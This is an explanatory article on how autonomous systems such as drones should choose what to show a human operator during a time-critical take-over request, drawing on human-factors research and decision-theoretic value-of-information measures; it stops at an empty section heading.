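# What an autonomous system should show a human operator when there are only seconds to act

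## What is the problem when a machine needs a human decision within seconds?

Software increasingly controls aircraft, drones, cars, ships and power grids by sensing what is happening and responding to it. Engineers call such a machine or network a cyber-physical system. It usually works without help, but sometimes the software finds no safe course of action and passes the decision to a person, who was not in control until then and may have only seconds to choose. The system's designers have to decide beforehand how it will select what that person sees and hears.

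A drone is flying itself at high altitude, in strong wind, towards a mountain. The wind makes it unstable, and the software hands the decision to someone on the ground who can see only the picture from the drone's camera, which shows the mountain but not the wind. That person would probably climb to clear the mountain, but the wind is stronger higher up, so the right choice is to descend. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this case to introduce an experiment with simulated drones. Their display surrounds the camera picture with ten icons: altitude, wind speed, weather, battery, propellers, camera, the drone's own speed, its distance from the remote control, its distance from the next obstacle, and whether it can land where it is. Two of the ten, wind speed and altitude, explain why the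 drone is in trouble.

### Terms

The person on the ground is the operator, who is trained to supervise the system and must decide or act when it cannot. An artifact is any object, condition or reading in the operator's surroundings that the system could show, such as an obstacle, a wind speed or a failed part. *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* (Damm, Hess and colleagues, 2024) defines an artifact as relevant if it could keep the system from achieving its goals. For a car driving in Paris, that includes the weather in Paris but not in Seattle. This test excludes little. All ten readings on the drone's display pass it, since a flat battery or a broken propeller can end a flight just as wind can.

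The test for a decisive artifact is narrower, because perceiving it must change which action the operator should take. Climbing is the sensible choice based on the picture alone, but descending is the sensible choice once the operator also knows the wind speed and altitude. The mountain is in plain view, so a message about it would add nothing. A battery level of 80 per cent doesn't change the decision, so the operator loses nothing by not reading it. At 4 per cent it could well be decisive, because the operator would have to look for a landing place at once. There can be no fixed list of decisive artifacts, since what is decisive depends on the situation and on what the operator already knows.

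A take-over request is the system's signal that the operator needs to decide or take control. The time budget runs from that request to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. In that time the operator has to gain situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what will follow. The drone operator can fail at any of these steps. He or she may overlook the wind speed, read it without connecting it to the drone's unsteady flight, or make the connection but not foresee that climbing will make things worse. An operator who has watched the whole flight already has part of this awareness, while one who turns to the screen from other work has almost none.

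### The people meant

In *A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II*, Bengler, Damm and colleagues (2024) assume that the operator is at least a semi-professional, trained in the applicable rules and the machine's capabilities and limits. This assumption affects how much the display must show. A trained drone pilot already knows that wind tends to increase with height, so the display needs to show only the current wind and height for the pilot to draw the conclusion. A novice would also need the explanation, which takes time.

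The assumption sometimes fails in practice. Gundappa and colleagues chose drones partly because people with little training may fly them, and they recruited participants online without asking for flying experience. Results from such participants are more informative about signs that anyone can understand than about how a professional would perform with the same display.

### The design question

Bengler and colleagues ask, roughly, how designers can make it more likely, as automation grows, that the human receives in real time the artifacts that are key to a correct control decision and focuses on exactly those. They also ask how anyone can check that the operator has perceived the information and interpreted it correctly.

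The word "exactly" makes the task hard. A display fails if it omits the wind speed, or if it shows the wind speed among nine other readings of the same size and colour and the operator looks at the battery first and runs out of time. The word "probability" allows for the fact that no display can guarantee perception. The task also assumes that the system can identify the key artifacts, which is difficult in a situation where its own software has found no safe course.

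*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human–robot teams that were scattered across 14 standards, reports and papers, and sorts them into categories. It separates information sharing, which keeps people aware of the system's state without steering them towards an action, from decision support, which includes data that the machine presents unprompted because a response is needed. A take-over request is decision support by this definition, even though it may show the same wind speed that counted as information sharing a minute earlier, when nothing was wrong.

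### Criticality, time stability and deadline

Bengler and colleagues describe each message between human and machine by three properties. One is criticality, which measures the risk that the team will miss its goals if the receiver does not perceive the message. A designer can estimate it by working out the worst that could happen if the message were missed. Missing the drone's wind speed could lead to the loss of the aircraft, while missing a battery reading of 80 per cent would have almost no effect. Criticality alone does not determine what to show. The mountain is highly critical because an operator who was unaware of it might fly into it, but the operator can already see it.

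Time stability is the longest a sender can wait before transmitting an updated value. The height of a mountain stays valid indefinitely, a battery level for perhaps a minute, and the strength of a gust for a second or two. If a message takes longer to read than its values stay valid, the operator acts on outdated figures. One way to avoid this is to send coarser information that stays true for longer, such as "wind above limit" instead of a speed in metres per second.

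The deadline is the latest time by which the operator must perceive a message, measured from when it is sent. It doesn't include the time the operator then needs to decide and act, or the time the machine needs to respond. To set the deadline, a designer therefore has to start from when the harm would occur and subtract the time those later steps take.

Whoever sends a description of the world must also attach an estimate of its confidence and precision because, as Damm and colleagues stress, no system observes its environment perfectly, and a wind sensor can be wrong. The more critical the description, the better that estimate has to be. But the operator then has to read the confidence estimate in the same few seconds as the wind speed.

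Some decisions must be made too quickly for a human to help. Bengler and colleagues divide control into levels, from values and long-range plans down to manoeuvres and reflexes. They rule out teamwork at the reflex level because each system has to react on its own within its own delay time. For example, when a gust tilts the drone, the software must correct the rotors by itself. A human can still contribute to manoeuvres, such as the choice between climbing and descending.

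### A shared vocabulary

A message can be short only if both sides already agree on what its parts mean. Bengler and colleagues therefore require an ontology for every type of team, which is a complete list of the things its members may need to communicate about, with their attributes and the relations between them. For a pedestrian, the attributes might include a maximum speed and how people typically move when they want to cross a street. The entries have several levels of detail, so a display can go from "congested junction" to "failed traffic light", or from "unstable drone" to "wind above limit".

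Their example of such a vocabulary comes from Edwin Hutchins's study of three pilots in a Boeing 727 simulator. An air traffic controller told the crew to contact Oakland Center on the frequency one thirty-two point eight. The captain, who was working the radio, was not sure of the number and did not repeat it back, as is customary. The first officer looked at him and said "Thirty two eight". This was enough, because both men knew that a number at this point in a flight is a radio frequency and that the leading "one" can be left out. Even so, 21 seconds passed between the controller's instruction and the captain's call on the new frequency. The crew was trained and the task was routine, but they spent part of that time confirming the number.

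The vocabulary is separate from the signs that stand for its entries. Bengler and colleagues want a fixed sign for each artifact, attribute and relation. They expect most signs not to be text, because the deadline and the limited capacity of human perception usually leave no room to read sentences. A sign can be an image, a sound or a vibration. Bengler and colleagues adopt four conditions from earlier work on visualization for turning data into images: an algorithm can compute the image, the viewer can work back from it to what matters in the data, the viewer has learned the code, and decoding takes little mental effort. The second condition is met if training and context let the operator recover the decisive aspect of the situation, even if the operator cannot recover every number.

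No such agreement exists for drones. Aviation has international standards for its vocabulary, but Gundappa and colleagues found no drone icons in the literature and drew their own. Their sign for altitude is a mountain with an upward arrow. If a real mountain were ahead, an operator who had not learned the sign could take it for a warning about the mountain, or even an instruction to climb.

### Where the seconds go

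Suppose the drone is lost 20 seconds after the wind first endangers it. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, and they assume the operator needs one second to take in each item.

| Part | Two items shown | Ten items shown |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the trouble | 2 s | 2 s |
| The software composes the message | 1 s | 1 s |
| The operator notices the request | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
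| The operator reads the items | 2 s | 10 s |
| The operator decides | 4 s | 4 s |
| The operator acts | 1 s | 1 s |
| The drone responds | 4 s | 4 s |
| Total | 15.5 s | 23.5 s |

If the system shows the operator two items, the drone descends 4.5 seconds before it would have been lost, but if it shows all ten, the operator's answer comes 3.5 seconds too late, even if it is correct.

Detection and composition happen before the request goes out, and the drone's response comes after the operator has acted. Strictly speaking, these parts lie outside the time budget, but every second they take shortens it. Here they leave 20 − 2 − 1 − 4 = 13 seconds. Deciding and acting take 5 of those, so the deadline for perception falls 8 seconds after the request. Noticing takes another 1.5 seconds, which leaves 6.5 for reading. In general, if *B* is the time budget and *r* the reading time per item, the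 number of items *n* that the operator can read in time is

*n* ≤ (*B* − noticing − deciding − acting) / *r*

which gives six items for the drone. The form of the message changes *r*. In the experiment by Gundappa and colleagues, a synthetic voice needed 3.2 seconds for "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude" and 2.1 seconds for "Strong wind! High altitude!" At the pace of the full sentence, about 1.6 seconds per item, the limit falls from six items to four. Speaking time is only a rough stand-in for reading time, and a practised operator may take in a familiar icon at a glance. The table also errs in the other direction, because it holds the decision at 4 seconds however many items there are, while the limits of memory and attention make it likely that ten items take longer to weigh than two.

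Engineers divide the interval in much the same way. For drones that must keep clear of other aircraft, NASA (2016) drew a timeline that runs from the alert on the traffic display, through the pilot's first response and successive edits to the flight path, to the aircraft's response time. In an analysis published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), nuclear engineers used a computer model of a reactor to find the latest time at which an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria, then compared it with the time the action takes. In the accidents they examined, the operator had time to spare.

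A single figure for each part leaves out differences between people and occasions. A time budget that is long enough on average will sometimes be too short, and the NRC has also funded research on estimating the probability that an operator needs more time than is available. When the margin is too small, what the system shows no longer matters much. A nuclear standard listed by GlobalSpec sets minimum response times for operators, which engineers use to determine whether a safety action can be left to a person or must be automatic.

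### Settings

The time available varies considerably between settings. In automated cars, which Gundappa and colleagues call the best-researched area for take-over requests, drivers often get less than ten seconds. Drone pilots work through a screen and a radio link and cannot feel what the aircraft is doing. On flight decks, trained crews watch the autopilot together and can correct one another. Control room operators at nuclear and other plants may have many minutes, but also many alarms to sort. Ships respond slowly to steering, so an officer on the bridge or a supervisor ashore may have to decide well before a collision looks imminent. Power grid operators supervise networks in which one failed line can overload the next. Damm and colleagues developed their account of relevant artifacts with examples from driving, surgery, aviation and emergency response, so applying it to ships and grids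 is an extrapolation.

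## How much can a trained person take in and decide within seconds?

The drone example allowed one second to read each item, four seconds to decide and one second to act. Psychologists have timed steps like these in laboratories, mostly with simple signs and keys. They commonly divide a response into three stages, as *The effect of task order predictability in audio-visual dual task performance* describes: perceiving the signal, choosing a response by a rule learned beforehand, and making the movement. Between perceiving and choosing, an operator who receives a take-over request must also find the decisive items among the others and hold them in mind long enough to combine them.

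The senses deliver far more information than these stages can use. One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Zheng and Meister, whose figures appear in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), put human sensory input at about a billion bits per second and behavioural output at about ten. The smaller figure includes only differences that change the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where the choice of key affects the text but the force of the keypress does not. Other researchers dispute the figure of ten. Reading runs at 28 to 45 bits per second, above which comprehension suffers, and speech carries about 39 in both fast and slow languages. These rates are for fluent activity, and an operator faced with an unexpected problem works much more slowly.

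### Noticing and searching

A person who is already watching a screen notices a change almost at once. *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays* (Coury and Boulette, 1992) cites experiments in which people noticed a simple figure, judged two of its properties, chose a response and pressed a key, all within 300 to 400 milliseconds. An operator who is busy elsewhere must also turn to the screen and work out what it shows, so the drone example assumed 1.5 seconds for noticing.

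Researchers measure visual search by varying the number of items on a screen and recording how much longer people take for each added item. In *Impact of active and latent concerns about COVID-19 on attention*, an online study that included standard search tasks, people searched displays of 8 and 16 items. Each extra item added 6.5 milliseconds when a single feature set the target apart, such as a red item among green ones, and 81.9 milliseconds when only a combination of features identified it. Doubling the display therefore added about 0.05 seconds to the easy search and 0.66 seconds to the hard one. This difference is the main argument for giving the target a conspicuous colour.

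People also need longer to establish that something is absent than to find it. In *Target familiarity and visual working memory do not influence familiarity effect*, where the targets were Chinese characters, the cost was 34 milliseconds per item with the target present and 72 with it absent. The simplest explanation is that people inspect items one at a time in random order, never return to one, and stop when they find the target. On average they then inspect about half the items if the target is there, and all of them if it is not:

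*T*(absent) = *a*₁ + *b* × *s*

*T*(present) = *a*₂ + *b* × *s* / 2

Here *s* is the number of items, *b* the time per item, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ the time for everything except searching. If *b* is 72 milliseconds, ten icons add 0.72 seconds to a search that finds nothing and 0.36 seconds to one that succeeds.

The model is too simple. *Estimating stimulus-processing time via position slopes in visual search* gives these equations but rejects their assumptions, so *b* is not a true processing time. People skip some items and revisit others, and *Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting Determine Target Absent Performance* attributes slow searches to both the time people spend on each item and the number of items. *Visual Search Revived* (Wolfe, 2016) defends the measurements as evidence about how search works, as long as nobody uses them to label a search simply as one-at-a-time or all-at-once.

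A bigger difficulty in applying these figures to a take-over request is that participants in search experiments know what they are looking for. The drone operator does not yet know that wind is the problem and so has to understand each reading before dismissing it, which takes much longer than rejecting a wrong shape.

### Holding items in working memory

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and combines information while deciding. *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* describes the three-part model that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. A phonological loop holds words, a visuo-spatial sketchpad holds images and positions, and a central executive controls the flow of information to and from both. In 2000, Baddeley added a fourth part, the episodic buffer, which combines different kinds of information. An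 operator who hears "strong wind" while looking at a mountain would hold the words in the loop and the mountain's position in the sketchpad, and combine them in the buffer.

Bengler and colleagues use this model in their design principles. They add a sensory buffer with almost unlimited capacity in front of working memory, and a long-term memory that supplies learned patterns, called schemata, which guide attention and make processing more efficient. One implication is that a voice message and a picture compete less for storage than two voice messages do, though the operator still needs the central executive to make sense of both.

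The best-known estimate of this store's capacity, about seven chunks, comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). A chunk is a group of elements that a person has learned to treat as one unit. Miller drew on an experiment by Hayes, in which people repeated lists read aloud at one item per second. They managed about nine binary digits, each worth one bit, and about five words drawn from a set of a thousand, each worth about ten bits. The number of items fell by less than half while the information per item rose tenfold, so Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks and not to bits. He illustrated how chunks grow with a man learning telegraph code, who at first hears each dot and dash separately, then hears letters, then words and finally whole phrases.

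Sidney Smith showed that people can learn to enlarge chunks deliberately. He taught them to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5, for instance. After five or ten minutes of study they could all repeat longer strings than before, though the gain was smaller than expected. Miller noted that the number seven turned up in several unrelated tasks, but he suspected "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

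Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates this with the string 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but four chunks for someone who knows each group. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories*, the range is three to five when people get little help from grouping or long-term memory. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when Chen and Cowan stopped participants from silently repeating a list of words, participants recalled about three chunks, whatever the length of the list or the size of the chunks.

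How much people can hold in mind also depends on the material. They can hold about eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colours, or one or two shaded cubes. Researchers disagree about what causes these limits. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes two main explanations. One is a shared supply of attention that can keep only a few chunks active, and the other is separate stores that each have their own limit.

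Bengler and colleagues still give a capacity of seven plus or minus two items for each memory store. For a take-over request, three or four is a safer assumption, because an operator who is reading new information and perhaps talking on the radio has little chance to repeat items silently. Keeping items on the screen reduces how much the operator must remember, but each look back takes time.

### Choosing and acting

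In 1885 the German researcher Merkel asked people to rest their fingers on ten keys. The Arabic numerals 1 to 5 stood for the fingers of the right hand and the Roman numerals I to V for those of the left, and each person raised the finger that matched the numeral shown. William Hick and Ray Hyman returned to such experiments in the 1950s and found that choice time rises with the logarithm of the number of options. The Hick–Hyman law for *n* equally likely options is

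choice time = *a* + *b* × log₂(*n* + 1)

where *a* covers everything that does not depend on the number of options and *b* is the time per bit. *Information Theory and Cognition* explains the added 1: Hick counted the absence of any signal as one more possibility.

The logarithm is 1.58 for two options and 2.81 for six. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* gives 30 to 40 milliseconds per bit for undemanding tasks. With *b* at 35 milliseconds and *a* assumed to be 0.3 seconds, choosing between two options takes 0.36 seconds and choosing among six takes 0.40. If the signs match the responses less naturally and *b* is assumed to be 150 milliseconds, the times become 0.54 and 0.72 seconds. Tripling the options adds less than a fifth of a second in either case.

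Hyman also varied how likely each signal was. An unlikely signal carries more information, so by the same law people respond to it more slowly, and emergency signals are usually unlikely. Laming later disputed the theory behind the law, but his objection doesn't affect the measured response times. According to *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, he objected that Hick had treated the person as a communication channel working at full capacity, which requires coding many signals together, while people in these experiments respond to one signal at a time.

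Practice is a more serious limit on the law. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites studies in which well-trained people responded equally fast regardless of the number of options. The experiments also leave out the hardest part of a take-over, because participants know beforehand which response belongs to which signal. The drone operator has to work out from the wind and height that the drone should descend, and the four seconds allowed for deciding are mainly for that reasoning.

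The movement itself is usually brief. Fitts extended the information measure from choosing to moving, and *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes his finding that people reach targets at a roughly constant rate in bits per second, so harder targets take proportionally longer. A small, distant button on a touchscreen takes longer to press than a key already under the finger. In their experiment, Coury and Boulette accepted key presses for up to half a second after the display had disappeared.

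### When two tasks arrive close together

People are slower to respond to a signal that arrives shortly after another, a delay psychologists call the psychological refractory period. The usual explanation, set out in *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, is that people can perceive two signals and carry out two movements largely in parallel but can choose only one response at a time.

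Suppose each signal takes 0.2 seconds to perceive and each choice takes 0.5 seconds, and the second signal comes 0.1 seconds after the first. The person perceives the second signal at 0.3 seconds but is busy with the first choice until 0.7 seconds, so the second response comes 0.4 seconds late. If the second signal comes at least 0.5 seconds after the first, there is no delay.

Some researchers think people make the choices one at a time as a strategy and could do otherwise. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* contrasts this account with the view that the bottleneck is built into the mind. If it is a strategy, training might remove some of the delay. The training study *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements* gives limited support for this, since practice helped with the trained task but did not carry over to other tasks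 that require choosing an action. Operators would therefore have to practise the combinations of tasks they will face.

Each additional item held in memory also delays a quick response to something else by about 46 milliseconds, according to *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures*. Four items would add less than 0.2 seconds, much less than a second decision would add. Requiring the operator to acknowledge an alarm while choosing between climbing and descending adds a second task during an urgent decision.

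### What time pressure adds

A deadline also changes how people decide. In one family of decision models, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then chooses. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) explains that a deadline may lower the threshold, which makes choices faster but less accurate. Attention also narrows to the most noticeable cues, and people have less opportunity to combine information systematically. Stress can impair memory and make people consider fewer alternatives and commit more strongly to their first choice. For the drone operator, the noticeable cue is the mountain in the camera picture, and the likely first choice is to climb.

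Even without a deadline, people seldom weigh every cue by its importance. *Data in context* (Müller, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) reviews research in which people relied on noticeable cues even when those cues were invalid, or dropped options that scored badly on the most important cue. As more information becomes available, many people use more of it up to a point, then use less. Overload makes decisions slower and worse, especially under time pressure, and can stop people from deciding at all.

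Coury and Boulette tested how time limits affect performance with two kinds of display. They trained 20 university students to use four variables, each with a value between 0 and 100, to identify which of four states an invented system was in. One group saw the values as numbers. The other saw a polygon whose shape depended on the same four values, so that a familiar shape could stand for a state. On the first day the students classified 384 cases at their own pace, with feedback, and only those who got at least 90 per cent of the last 100 right could continue. On the second day they classified 256 cases without feedback under each of three time limits, which were meant to be 100, 50 and 25 per cent of each person's average time in training.

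| Display | No time limit | 100% of own time | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, share correct | 98% | 90% | 88% | 58% |
| Polygon, share correct | 93% | 81% | 80% | 73% |

With no time limit, the students took 3.66 seconds to classify a case from the numbers and 1.77 seconds from the polygon. Identifying one of four states requires at most two bits of information, so even the polygon group processed at most about 1.1 bits per second, far below the rate for typing or reading.

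The full-time condition shows the effect of having a deadline at all. Students with the numbers had 3.66 seconds, their average response time the day before, but they responded after 2.18 seconds and made more errors. Some of the extra errors may have come from slower cases running out of time and from the lack of feedback. Halving the time made almost no further difference. At a quarter of the time, about 0.9 seconds for four numbers, accuracy fell sharply, and more than half of the errors for both displays were missed responses.

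The polygon held up better under the shortest limit, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. Coury and Boulette's table lists a display time of 599 milliseconds for that condition, which is about a third of the group's unhurried time rather than a quarter (441 milliseconds). The polygon also did worse in ambiguous cases, where the values lay near the border between two states, while accuracy with the numbers hardly depended on ambiguity until time became very short. Coury and Boulette therefore suggest showing both forms. Their participants were students doing an abstract task in which mistakes had no consequences, so the pattern is more likely to apply to real operators than the exact percentages are.

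### What training changes

In the same experiment, practice cut the average time with the numbers from 6.14 seconds in the first training session to 3.63 in the second, and with the polygon from 3.53 to 1.80. Learned patterns make this possible by turning several items into one chunk. Chase and Simon (1973), cited in *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019), found that chunk size differs with expertise. An experienced pilot may take "strong wind", "high altitude" and "unsteady flight" as one familiar problem, while a novice sees three facts.

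Bengler and colleagues describe the effect of training using Jens Rasmussen's three levels of processing. Skill-based processing takes little conscious thought, as when a driver keeps a car in its lane. In rule-based processing, a person recognises a learned sign and responds with a learned action. Knowledge-based processing takes the most mental effort and is for new situations, where the person must analyse what is happening and work out a solution. After training, a person can use rule-based processing in a situation that previously required knowledge-based processing.

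The psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make decisions and found that they rarely compared a list of options. They recognised a situation as a familiar kind, which suggested a workable action. They then imagined carrying it out, and if they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the action or considered another. Klein called these recognition-primed decisions. An expert who decides this way needs the few cues that identify the situation, not a complete list of readings.

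Critics of relying on recognition point out that an autonomous system handles familiar situations itself and is likely to hand over the unfamiliar ones. The operator may then mistake an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one. For example, a pilot who has often climbed to clear high ground may see the mountain and climb again, into stronger wind. Bengler and colleagues say more generally that experts' shortcuts save mental effort, but that over time experts' beliefs can become limited to what they strongly expect to perceive.

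A situation that is new to the software may be familiar to the operator. For example, a sensor fault may leave the drone without a safe plan while an experienced pilot sees nothing unusual. Neerincx and colleagues cite Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that experts' simple rules can do better than full analysis when conditions are volatile and uncertain. They also recommend rehearsing rare situations in simulators and preparing "plays", which are patterns of coordinated action agreed in advance, as in team sports. In Klein's account, operators also imagine an action before taking it, which can expose a mistake before they make it.

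These replies only partly answer the objection. Simulator training covers only situations that someone has thought of, and imagining the result of an action takes time and requires the right facts, including the wind speed. Simple rules work when experience has taught the person which cues to trust, but people have little chance to learn this for a rare combination of faults. A designer can reasonably expect an expert to recognise the parts of a problem quickly, but should not count on the expert recognising the whole.

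### How many unfamiliar items fit

We can make a rough estimate by combining these findings with the drone's time budget. In Coury and Boulette's experiment, the students with numbers took about 1.5 seconds per value in the first training session and 0.9 by the end. Both times include choosing and pressing the key, so one second is a fair assumption for reading an unfamiliar item. As in the drone example, noticing takes 1.5 seconds and acting takes 1. Deciding takes 1 second if the operator has rehearsed the choice and 4 seconds if the choice is new.

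The operator can hold four items in mind at once. To read more, they must first reduce each group of four to a single conclusion, such as "the engines are fine". The estimate allows 4 seconds for that, but this is a guess, and the figures for 30 seconds depend on it.

| Time budget | Items, rehearsed choice | Items, new choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1 | 0 |
| 10 s | 4 | 3 |
| 30 s | 12 | 8 |

With a 10-second budget and a rehearsed choice, the operator has time to read six items but can remember only four. The same memory limit reduces the six items calculated earlier for the drone's 13-second budget to four. At 1.5 seconds per item, the numbers become 1, 4 and 8 for a rehearsed choice and 0, 2 and 8 for a new one. With a 5-second budget and a new choice, the operator would be too late even with no extra items to read, because noticing, deciding and acting alone take 6.5 seconds.

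## How can a system calculate which information is worth the time it takes to read?

An operator with ten seconds to act can use perhaps three or four unfamiliar readings, but the drone's display has ten. The system can choose which to show by calculating how much each reading is likely to improve the outcome of the operator's action. Horvitz and Barry (1995) developed this calculation in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* for flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston. Eric Horvitz worked on decision theory at Microsoft Research, and Matthew Barry was a propulsion engineer at NASA's Johnson Space Center.

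### Why free information can have a cost

In decision theory, free information cannot make a rational decision worse on average, since the person can always ignore it. Displaying the wind speed is not free, even though the drone's sensors have already measured it, because the operator has to spend time reading it. Too many items can also cause overload.

Reading time matters because outcomes get worse while the operator reads. Horvitz and Barry express this with a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, which they write as *u*(*A*, *H*, *t*). *A* is the action, *H* is the true state of the machine and its surroundings, and *t* is the delay before the operator acts. Descending out of strong wind after two seconds can thus have a higher utility than the same descent after ten. Nobody knows *H* for certain, so the expected utility of an action is an average over the possible states, weighted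 by their probabilities:

*EU*(*A*, *t*) = Σ *p*(*H* | *E*) × *u*(*A*, *H*, *t*)

The sum runs over all states *H*, and *p*(*H* | *E*) is the probability of a state given the evidence *E*. These probabilities also depend on background knowledge, such as how often a part fails, but the formulas leave this out for brevity.

Engineers could instead model how a fault develops from one second to the next. But *Time-Critical Action*, a later paper by Horvitz and Seiver on the same method, reports that it was less work to ask experts directly for the value of each outcome after a given delay.

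### Expected value of revealed information

The simplest measure ignores time. The expected value of revealed information (EVRI) is the gain in expected outcome when an expert sees an additional item. Suppose the system has a complete set of data, *D*, and the operator sees only a part of it, *E*. The system first works out which action an ideal expert would choose from that part alone:

*best*(*E*) = the action with the highest Σ *p*(*H* | *E*) × *u*(*A*, *H*)

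It then values any action with the probabilities that all the data support:

*V*(*A*) = Σ *p*(*H* | *D*) × *u*(*A*, *H*)

If *e* is the additional item, or group of items, then

EVRI = *V*(*best*(*E* + *e*)) − *V*(*best*(*E*))

The two steps use different probabilities because the operator can base a choice only on what is on the screen, while the result depends on the actual wind. The complete data give the best available estimate of that wind.

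In the drone example, using invented numbers, climbing is worth 0 points in strong wind and 100 otherwise. Descending is worth 80 in strong wind and 60 otherwise. Without the wind icon, the operator puts the probability of strong wind at 0.2, but the probability based on all the data is 0.9.

| Action | In strong wind | Otherwise | Expected value at 0.2 | Expected value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
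| Climb | 0 | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Descend | 80 | 60 | 64 | 78 |

Without the icon, climbing appears to be worth 80 and descending 64, so the operator climbs, but the true value of climbing is 10. With the icon, the operator descends, which is worth 78. The EVRI of the icon is therefore 78 − 10 = 68.

A reading that doesn't change the action has an EVRI of zero, even if it looks alarming, so EVRI is a numerical test of whether an artifact is decisive.

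The older measure, the expected value of information, applies before anyone knows what a sensor will read. An engineer could use it to decide whether to fit the drone with a perfect wind sensor. If the probability of strong wind is 0.2, a drone with the sensor will descend one time in five, for 80 points, and climb the other four times, for 100 points. That averages 96 points, compared with 80 for always climbing, so the sensor is worth 16 points. The icon scores much more because the display system already has a reading that shows strong wind.

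EVRI can also be negative. Suppose the operator has seen the wind icon and is about to descend. The system then shows a genuine forecast of calm weather, which brings the operator's estimate back down to 0.2. The operator climbs instead, so the forecast has an EVRI of −68. The system's estimate of 0.9 already included the forecast, along with other readings that outweighed it, but the operator had not seen those readings. A display that followed the formula would leave the forecast out.

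### Subtracting the reading time

The net expected value of revealed information (NEVRI) also counts the loss caused by reading. Let *t*(*E*) be the time the operator needs to read *E*, and let *best* and *V* now use the utility after that delay:

NEVRI = *V*(*best*(*E* + *e*), *t*(*E* + *e*)) − *V*(*best*(*E*), *t*(*E*))

Suppose the drone loses 5 points for every second of delay and the wind icon takes 2 seconds to read. The descent is then worth 78 − 10 = 68, while an immediate climb is still worth 10, so the icon's NEVRI is 68 − 10 = 58. The icon is worth showing if it takes less than 13.6 seconds to read. A battery reading that takes 1 second and doesn't change the decision has a NEVRI of −5.

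Delay can change which action is best, as well as reduce an action's value. After a few seconds the drone may be too close to the mountain to climb over it in any wind, so the formula recalculates the best action for each delay. Horvitz and Barry treat the reading time as known, but note that the formula extends easily to cases where it is uncertain.

### Allowing for an operator who may err

NEVRI assumes that the operator reads slowly but reasons like an ideal expert. The expected value of displayed information (EVDI) replaces this assumption with a prediction of what the particular operator will do:

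EVDI = Σ *p*(*A* | *E*, *e*) × *V*(*A*, *t*(*E* + *e*)) − Σ *p*(*A* | *E*) × *V*(*A*, *t*(*E*))

The sums run over the actions. *p*(*A* | *E*) is the probability that this operator takes action *A* after seeing *E*, and *p*(*A* | *E*, *e*) is the probability after also seeing the additional item *e*.

Suppose a less experienced operator descends with probability 0.2 before seeing the wind icon and 0.6 after. Before delay is counted, the expected values are

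without the icon: 0.2 × 78 + 0.8 × 10 = 23.6

with the icon: 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 10 = 50.8

The gain is 27.2, and subtracting 10 for the 2 seconds of reading leaves an EVDI of 17.2, compared with 58 for the ideal expert. The icon is worth its reading time only if it raises the probability of descending by at least about 15 percentage points (10 / 68). An icon that operators often misread may fall short of this threshold even if it shows the decisive fact.

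*p*(*A* | *E*) is hard to obtain. In Houston, expert trainers first modelled what trainees would believe after seeing certain data. They started with the experts' Bayesian network, a diagram of faults and sensor readings linked by probabilities, and removed the distinctions and connections that trainees had not yet learned. Horvitz and Barry then tried two ways of predicting actions from these beliefs. One assumes that trainees choose whatever looks best to them. The other, more cautious, assumes only that the better an action looks to trainees, the more likely they are to take it. Because EVDI requires this extra modelling, Horvitz and Barry recommended it for training and preferred EVRI for live operations, where only experts made decisions.

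### Urgency and deadlines

Horvitz and Seiver use the term "urgency" for losses that grow with every delay, such as a constant loss of 5 points per second. Under a deadline, delay causes little or no loss up to some moment and a large loss after it. They also describe mixtures of these forms and uncertain deadlines, where engineers know only a range of possible moments and their probabilities.

The form matters a lot for the drone. Suppose the operator has 7 seconds for reading and each icon takes 0.8 seconds to read, so all ten take 8 seconds. With a steady loss of 5 points per second, the descent would still be worth 78 − 40 = 38 points, and showing all ten icons would be 28 points better than showing none. But if the drone hits the mountain when the 7 seconds are over, no action after that is worth anything, and showing all ten is 10 points worse than showing none.

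Under a pure deadline, eight icons that take 6.4 seconds to read, just in time, score the same as two icons that take 1.6 seconds. An uncertain deadline removes this tie. If the last safe moment is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 10 seconds, the operator is sure to finish two icons in time, but has a 40 per cent chance of finishing eight too late and a 67 per cent chance with ten.

Horvitz and Seiver calculate the expected cost of delayed action by subtracting the value of the best action after the delay from the value of the best action now. In their medical example, the program found that an unconscious motorcyclist most likely had severe permanent brain damage, but faster treatment would not usually change the outcome of such an injury. The program also gave a probability of 0.1 to bleeding inside the skull, and immediate transport could make a large difference if he had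 it. A display that ranks problems by probability would put the brain damage first, even though the bleeding is more urgent.

The fault may also have started before anyone noticed it. If losses grow faster the longer a fault lasts, the added loss from two more seconds depends on how long it has already lasted, and the system may have to estimate that too.

### Items that matter only together

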